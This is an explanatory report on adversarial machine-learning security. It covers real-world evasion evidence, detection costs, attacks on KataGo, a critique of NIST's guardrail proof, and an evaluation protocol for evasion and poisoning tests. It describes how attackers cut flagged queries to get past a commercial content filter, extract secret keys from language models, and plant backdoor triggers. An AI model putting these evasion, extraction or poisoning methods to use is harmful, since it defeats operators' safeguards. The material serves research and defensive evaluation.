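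In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that this is the normal pattern. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no case that involved adversarial examples or gradients. In their study of phishing pages, described in the first section, most of the pages that confused the commercial detector looked unlike anything in its training data, and the deliberate tricks they found were decades old.

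Skilled people can evade a detector without optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so counting queries alone may overlook a large amount of time spent on an attack.

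As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. Such attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a successful one could look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't prove their claim. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) adds that the reporting of AI security incidents lacks practical standards, so many cases may never reach a database. Attackers can also search without gradients, as Square Attack does, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that real attackers might work this way.

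Surveys of companies find few attacks on the models themselves. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), and 24 had seen someone circumvent an AI system. Only five of the 24 described evasion or poisoning. Six described data breaches, four described attacks unrelated to machine learning, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

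In two of those five cases, self-driving cars misread images, but the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The clearest case of poisoning required no technical skill. Employees who labeled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

Practitioners who considered evasion irrelevant most often said that outsiders couldn't reach the data their model would process. The later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues suggests that this is true for many companies but far from all:

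| What outsiders could do, according to respondents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Meet the conditions for white-box evasion | 4.1% |
| Meet the conditions for black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Access the training data | 6.6% |
| Send the model an unlimited number of queries | 15.5% |

White-box tests, which produce most published robust accuracies, therefore simulate an attacker whom few of these companies face directly. But the respondents could report only the access they knew about. Nearly half of them also adapted third-party models. If such a model is public, an attacker can download it and prepare attacks on a model similar to the company's own.

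### Costs that accuracy leaves out

A model in a large system may receive only a small part of what attackers send. Facebook's spam detector, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers. The upper layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries, and not all of them use machine learning. Deep learning is used mainly in the bottom layer, which few events reach. The system combines the outputs of several layers and delays its response, so a spammer may not find out what triggered detection. An evaluator who measured only the robust accuracy of the bottom layer's model would miss most of this protection.

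Detection also hinders attackers, but a robustness test counts an attack as a success no matter how many of its queries are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 244 flagged queries for the RayS attack. If a site closes an account after ten flagged images, that attack would use up 25 accounts. Boundary Attack, an older method that looks for changes with a small L2 distance, needed 3,843 flagged queries, or 385 accounts.

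Attackers can adapt to this defence. Debenedetti and colleagues modified RayS so that it triggered 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flags, which would reduce the 25 accounts to between 10 and 12, but it sent 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. They used the modified attack to get past a commercial filter for sexual images. Avoiding flags was much harder under L2, where their stealthiest attack triggered 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flags but needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. A limit on total uploads could therefore stop it.

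These limits do little against an attacker who has a copy of the model, or a similar enough one, because the attacker can search for an adversarial image in private and upload only the finished version.

### A less robust model in a monitored system

Suppose a mail provider can afford either a hardened spam filter, which it updates once a month, or an ordinary filter with staff who read user reports and block new campaigns. Spammers launch 100 campaigns, each with its own disguised message, and send 1,000 copies a day until the provider blocks them.

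| | Hardened filter | Ordinary filter with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 75% | 55% |
| Campaigns that get through | 25 | 45 |
| Days until the provider blocks each one | 30 | 2 |
| Spam messages delivered | 750,000 | 90,000 |

The less robust filter lets through nearly twice as many campaigns but delivers less than an eighth as much spam. It is the better choice if the staff block each campaign within about 16 days.

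The gap between the hardened filter and the monitored one is smaller against a persistent spammer. Suppose a spammer tries a new message every day until one gets through, and starts again whenever the provider blocks it. Against the hardened filter, the spammer fails for three days on average and then gets spam through for 30, so spam gets through on 91% of days. Against the monitored filter, the spammer fails for 1.2 days on average and then gets spam through for two, so spam gets through on 62% of days. Monitoring still helps, partly because the spammer has to write about 21 new messages a month instead of four.

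The hardened filter would do even better with the same staff, letting through 50,000 messages in the original example. Robustness still matters, but a company with limited money may gain more from responding quickly. A fast response works against spam because the harm builds up over time. It is of little use when a single successful attack is enough to do the harm, as when an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger.

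### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is an unusually clear test of whether a system's general strength protects it from attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, the leading open-source Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and it plays better the more of these "visits" it makes. The attacking program won all 1,048 games in one test against KataGo without search. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo made 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, and 72% when KataGo made 10 million.

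The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, then capturing the group, which KataGo does not recognise is in danger. KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. The other defences were nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other, and a new program built on a different type of neural network.

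| Defence | Original attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | New attacker's computing, relative to the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Training on ring positions | 0% | 91%, with a different trick | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | low single digits | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | low single digits | 81% | under 5% |
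| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% | – |

The win rates come from different amounts of search, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But all three defences would have scored almost perfectly on a benchmark made up of only the original attack. Most of the new attackers still used rings, with different shapes or surroundings. A person who understands the trick can easily defend against all of these variations.

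The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against a program limited to 512 visits won only 4% when the limit was 4,096. Another attacker still won 42% against the same defended program at 65,536 visits. All the attackers could query the defended network freely during training, which a commercial service might prevent. But a human expert learned to carry out several of the attacks by hand, so restricting queries would not remove a weakness that people already know about.

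### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

Tseng and colleagues tested particular defences, whereas Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, tries to prove a limit that applies to all defences in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). NIST said in a statement on 9 June 2026 that the proof shows no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here are the rules, filters and other controls meant to stop an AI system from giving unacceptable answers.

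The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and the checker can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". For any n, this is true of some blocked prompts, because there are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.
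2. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. A program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified one, and output that x.
3. This program needs only a fixed amount of code plus enough bits to write down n. If n is a million, n takes 20 bits, so with 10,000 bits of fixed code the whole program is 10,020 bits long.
4. The program is far shorter than n and yet outputs x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any x, even where it is true.

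This version assumes prompts of unlimited length and unlimited computing power. Another version covers real models, which accept only a limited amount of text, and assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts.

This argument doesn't establish NIST's conclusion, because it doesn't show that some harmful prompt gets through. The truth that the checker misses is about the length of computer programs, and the policy already blocks the prompt x. A rule that blocks every prompt is finite and stops every attack, so the conclusion can hold only for systems that also have to stay useful. It may well be right for those, but the better evidence comes from experiments such as those of Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past all 12 defences they tested.

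Vassilev notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. The proof also gives no estimate of how rare such prompts are, so it can't show whether one system is safer than another.

NIST concludes that developers should keep working on security after release. It recommends that red teams, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, constantly search for new adversarial prompts, and that developers keep updating the guardrails to block them. Organisations should also plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack cost more than attackers can afford.

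This advice is sound even without the proof, but judging by the Go results, following it could take a lot of computing. Over nine rounds of attack and defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them, and the finished program still lost to new variations of the same trick.

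## An evaluation protocol for meaningful comparisons

The constant testing NIST recommends helps only if each result is meaningful. That depends partly on choosing the threat model, the budget and the measure before seeing the results, because a researcher who chooses them afterward can usually find a combination that looks good.

The best-known checklist for evasion tests comes from Carlini and colleagues, who warn readers not to follow it mechanically. A useless defence could satisfy every item, and the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest of its time, did not. The following protocol puts the main items in order and adds what chance variation and poisoning require:

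1. State the claim and the threat model.
2. Fix an undefended baseline.
3. Tune attacks and defences on data kept apart from the test set.
4. Run a standard set of attacks, then an adaptive one.
5. Check for signs that the attacks failed.
6. Repeat the experiment with new seeds and targets.
7. Report intervals, clean accuracy and false alarms.
8. Release the models and code.

### Claim, baseline and tuning

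A claim has to be specific enough for an experiment to refute it. "This spam filter is robust" is too vague. A testable claim would be "At most 20% of the spam this filter now catches would get through if the spammer had a copy of the filter and changed at most ten words."

The right threat model depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues list three common purposes: stopping a real attacker, finding out how badly a system could fail in unpredictable surroundings, and measuring progress towards human abilities. A spam filter that outsiders can't inspect therefore needs a different test from a self-driving car's vision system, whose makers want to know the worst case.

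The defender may keep a secret from the attacker, as cryptographers do with keys, if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out from queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet both conditions. An attacker can recover a fixed secret vector added to every output by subtracting the expected output from the observed one, so such a vector does not qualify.

The baseline is the same model, trained in the same way, without the defence. It shows what the defence improves and what it worsens. It also tests the attack, since an attack that fails on an undefended model is almost certainly faulty. Many defences include extra changes, such as a new layer that offsets some side effect. Carlini and colleagues advise removing only the protective parts and attacking what remains. If the model still looks robust, the extra changes are probably obstructing the attack.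 A comparison with earlier defences should use the lowest accuracy under attack that anyone has since measured for each one.

Tuning on separate data prevents a mistake that Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call biased parameter selection. If a developer tries 20 detection thresholds on the test set and reports the best, part of that threshold's advantage is luck with those inputs and will disappear in use. Reporting the best of many sets of poisons is also misleading, because a real poisoner usually gets one chance. In an evasion attack, however, an attacker with a copy of the model can try many settings on each input and keep whichever works, so an evaluator may do the same.

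### Attacks and checks

The evaluator runs the standard attacks first because they take little compute and allow comparisons with other models. If these attacks refute the claim, the evaluator can stop.

A standard set should contain attacks that work in different ways. PGD and the older Basic Iterative Method differ only in PGD's random starting point, so running both adds little. Testing only with the attack used in adversarial training is risky, because the model may have learned to block only that attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend including an attack that uses no gradients, one that uses only the model's final answer, and images made to fool the undefended baseline. *Evaluating the Evaluators* notes that attack software should keep the best altered image it finds, whereas many libraries return the last one.

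The adaptive attack requires more thought. Tramèr and colleagues began by reading each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable. They then designed a loss that targeted the suspected weakness, chose a method for minimising it, and revised both after each attempt. A new attack also needs to be tested on a defence that others have already broken, or on a model made weak on purpose. If it fails there, its failure against the new defence is not evidence of robustness. For a defence that uses randomness, the evaluator can fix the random choices, confirm that the attack works, and then gradually restore the randomness.

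The evaluator next looks for the warning signs described earlier, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. Carlini and colleagues suggest running attacks from at least ten random starting points. They report that attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one published case required a million.

### Repeats, reporting and release

Repeating the experiment with new seeds and targets shows whether the result comes from the method or from one lucky run, and the earlier formulas show how many repeats a claim needs. Standard software often doesn't calculate uncertainty intervals. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 programs that run machine-learning evaluations and found that only 13 estimated the uncertainty of their scores.

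Evaluations should report clean accuracy beside every robustness score. Carlini and colleagues note that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and do little harm. If a defence rejects suspicious inputs, the evaluation should also include a curve showing how many ordinary inputs it rejects at each threshold.

False alarms need separate attention because attacks are usually rare. Arp and colleagues describe a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. With 100 attacks among 10,000 harmless inputs, it raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about half of its alarms are wrong even though its accuracy is 99%.

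Accuracy can also stay high when detection falls. Arp and colleagues trained Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores. It caught 96.4% of the malware. When all the apps came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless was the web address of Google's store, so the detector had partly learned to recognise where apps came from. An attacker might evade such a detector by adding that address to a malicious app, and this would reveal a flaw in the data as much as in the learning method.

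Releasing the code lets others find mistakes the evaluator missed. The released model should be the one that produced the published figures, since a retrained copy may behave differently. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a simple command that runs the complete defence on a single input.

Papers that test language models should report the exact model version too. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key to protect and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. Papers should also report the compression level, because the direction of its effect is hard to predict. One copy of CodeLlama leaked the key in 18.2% of attempts at full precision and 69.5% when compressed to two bits per parameter. Evertz and colleagues suggest that heavy compression makes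 models more vulnerable, but a copy of Llama 2 leaked the key less often at two bits (1.6%) than at full precision (6.1%).

### How often papers make these errors

Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers on language models and security, from 2023 and 2024, for nine common errors. The table includes papers where an error was only partly present and, among the language-model papers, those where it was probably present.

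| Error | Survey | Papers affected | Protocol step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that don't represent the real problem | Arp and colleagues | 90% | 1 |
| Use of information that wouldn't be available in practice | Arp and colleagues | 73% | 3 |
| Attacks on the model itself not properly considered | Arp and colleagues | over 50% | 1 |
| Unsuitable performance measures | Arp and colleagues | over 50% | 7 |
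| Model version not fully identified | Evertz and colleagues | 86% | 8 |
| Test data included in the training data | Evertz and colleagues | 65% | 3 |
| Conclusions extended to untested models | Evertz and colleagues | 47% | 1 |

Every paper in the older survey had at least three of the ten errors, and every paper in the newer one had at least one of the nine. Papers in the older survey discussed only 22% of their errors to some extent, and those in the newer one discussed 16%. None of the papers that failed to identify their models mentioned this omission, which is probably the easiest error to fix. When Arp and colleagues contacted the papers' authors, 49 of 135 replied, and all agreed that their own paper might contain at least one error.

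Most of the 30 older papers use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, and about half of the newer ones study the security of language models themselves. The percentages therefore show which errors are common in security research, but they aren't estimates of how many robustness scores are wrong.

### Additions for poisoning

In a poisoning test, every condition needs its own training run. A test of a defence needs four kinds of model:

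| | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Starting point for all comparisons | Shows whether the attack works |
| With defence | Shows what the defence costs | Shows how much of the attack remains |

Leaving out any of the four makes the result ambiguous. For example, if an attack succeeds 5% of the time against a defended model, the defence may be excellent, or the attack may not work even without it. A test with three different numbers of poisoned examples and ten repeats requires 80 training runs, because each of the four datasets (one clean and three poisoned) needs ten runs with the defence and ten without.

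Each repeat should use new poisoned examples and a new target as well as new starting weights. Otherwise the interval describes a single batch of poisons, which may have been unusually effective or ineffective. The report should give the number of poisons, the size of the training set and the poisoning rate.

For a backdoor, the evaluator also tests the trigger on the clean model and subtracts that success rate from the poisoned model's.

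Ready-made tests of this kind are scarce for agents. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and concluded that no benchmark covers attacks that build up over several sessions or lie hidden in training data or model weights. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the survey describes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for backdoors in language models. But anyone testing whether an agent's stored memories can be poisoned over several weeks will probably have to build the test.

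### A version for one student with one graphics card

A student can follow most of this protocol in about a day of computing. The example compares label flipping, a backdoor and PGD on one network design, ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10. All three attacks are meant to make the network classify images of one class (the source) as another (the target).

The student divides the 50,000 training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for tuning, and saves the 10,000 test images for the end. The student then arranges the ten classes in a random circle and does ten runs. In each run, the source is a different class and the target is the next class around the circle. Every class is therefore the source once and the target once, and every test image is attacked in exactly one run.

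In each run, the student trains seven networks with the same random seed:

- one on clean data
- three on data in which 45, 450 or 2,250 of the 4,500 source images carry the target's label
- three on the same relabelled data, with a small patch added to the relabelled images as a trigger.

Poisoned examples make up 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the training set. Because both poisoning attacks use the same images and labels, any difference in their results comes from the patch.

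The student uses PGD to attack the clean network with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 colour levels. Each attack is targeted at the target class and runs from ten random starts, with 50 steps per start and a step size of a quarter of the budget. The student then rounds the images to whole colour levels before scoring them. The small budgets matter most, since PGD will probably succeed on nearly every image at 8 levels. An adaptive attack is unnecessary because the network has no defence. To check PGD, the student doubles the number of steps and tries a gradient-free attack on 100 of the tuning images.

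The student tunes each attack in a pilot, using a pair of classes that the main runs don't use, so that each has a similar chance to improve. The student tries three ways of choosing the images to relabel, four patches for the backdoor, and four combinations of loss and step size for PGD, and keeps the best of each. This takes eight more training runs, for a total of 78.

If each training run makes 30 passes through the data and takes 15 minutes, the 78 runs take 19.5 hours. Attacking 1,000 images at four budgets, with ten starts of 50 steps each, means processing two million images, compared with 1.35 million in a training run. PGD therefore takes about 22 minutes for each clean network, or 3.7 hours in all.

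The student fills in one row of the table below for each limit. Each entry is the mean of the ten runs with a 95% interval, which for ten runs extends 0.72 standard deviations on either side.

| Test | Attacker's limit | Clean accuracy | Source images labelled as target | Other images labelled as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean network, unaltered images | None | … | … | … |
| Clean network, patch added | One patch | – | … | … |
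| Clean network, random noise | 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels | – | … | – |
| Clean network, PGD | 1, 2, 4 or 8 levels | – | … | – |
| Flipped labels, unaltered images | 45, 450 or 2,250 images | … | … | … |
| Backdoor, unaltered images | 45, 450 or 2,250 images | … | … | … |
| Backdoor, patch added | 45, 450 or 2,250 images | – | … | … |

The fourth column divides by all 1,000 source images for every attack, so the rates are comparable. The last column counts false alarms. To compare two attacks, the student subtracts one rate from the other within each run and calculates the interval from the ten differences. The next table lists the possible results and the conclusions they support, using X for the measured figure.

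| Result | Justified sentence |
|---|---|
| The patch works better on the backdoored networks than on the clean ones, and the interval for the difference excludes zero | "Poisoning 450 of 45,000 images raised the patch's success rate by X points." |
| The interval for that difference includes zero | "There is no clear evidence that the poison made the patch work." |
| The backdoor works, and any loss of clean accuracy is too small to detect | "Clean accuracy did not reveal this backdoor." |
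| Flipped labels cause more of these errors, and the interval excludes zero | "Flipping 450 labels raised this error rate by X points." |
| The interval for flipped labels includes zero | "Ten runs showed no clear effect of 45 flipped labels, but an increase of up to X points remains plausible." |
| PGD succeeds more often than random noise | "An attacker with a copy of the network can cause this error in X% of source images by changing each colour value by at most 2 levels." |
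| PGD does no better than random noise | "The attack probably failed, so this is no evidence of robustness." |
| PGD beats the backdoor at some limits and loses at others | "The order of the two attacks depends on the limits." |
| PGD beats the backdoor at every pair of limits | "Within the limits tested, PGD caused this error more often than the backdoor." |

No result would show that evasion is more dangerous than poisoning, because colour levels and poisoned images have no common unit. The conclusions also apply only to this network design and dataset until someone repeats the experiment on others.

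### What the law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which metric they used. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't specify an attack, an attack budget or a minimum score, but it asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

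Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

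Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. It is EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), and it covers quality management (how a provider organises and documents its work). The others were still in development. The European Ombudsman called on 27 November for more openness about how the standards are written, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It points companies to a code of practice, but following the code doesn't bring the same legal presumption.

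NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2025 taxonomy covers attacks, mitigations and the limits of those mitigations. The draft by Hamin and colleagues is meant to provide a common language that will "inform other standards and future practice guides" for assessing security, but it does not prescribe a test.

None of these texts sets a particular robustness test or a passing score. Until a standard does, a provider who runs only FGSM and one who commissions an adaptive attack can both call their system's robustness appropriate, although a regulator might disagree. A minimum score alone would not fix this, because a provider who had to show 60% robust accuracy but could choose the attack would pass most easily by choosing a weak one. A standard that required the steps of a sound evaluation and made the attack code open to inspection would be harder to game.

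### Cost and reproducibility

Most defences don't need full adaptive testing, which takes expert time that many developers don't have. Suppose a standard set of attacks takes two hours per defence and an adaptive attack takes 40. Testing 20 defences adaptively would take 800 hours. If the standard attacks refute the claims of 12 and only the other eight go on to adaptive testing, the total is 360 hours.

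Working code would save even more time, because Athalye and colleagues spent much longer rebuilding defences than attacking them. AI agents can also make a cheap first attempt at an adaptive attack.

Another advantage of fixed benchmarks, as their supporters argue, is that anyone can rerun them and get the same score. That score can still be wrong, as AutoAttack's was for the k-Winners Take All network. A successful adaptive attack is also easy to check once the attacker publishes the altered images. A thousand CIFAR-10 images take up about three megabytes, and anyone with the model can confirm in seconds that it misclassifies them.

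The effort behind an adaptive attack is much harder to standardise. A defence may look worse than another only because experts attacked it for a month rather than a day. Reporting two scores deals with much of this problem. Evaluators can use accuracy under the fixed attacks to compare models, and the lowest accuracy under any attack, reported with the hours spent, to judge whether a claim holds. RobustBench already publishes both scores, though not the hours. If an adaptive attack lowers one defence's accuracy below its rival's score under the fixed attacks, the rival needs a similar amount of adaptive testing before anyone can call it better.

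The maintainers can then add successful adaptive attacks to the next numbered version of the fixed set and rerun them on older models where they apply. For language models, some test cases should stay private or change regularly, because a model that has learned to refuse the published attacks may still answer new ones.
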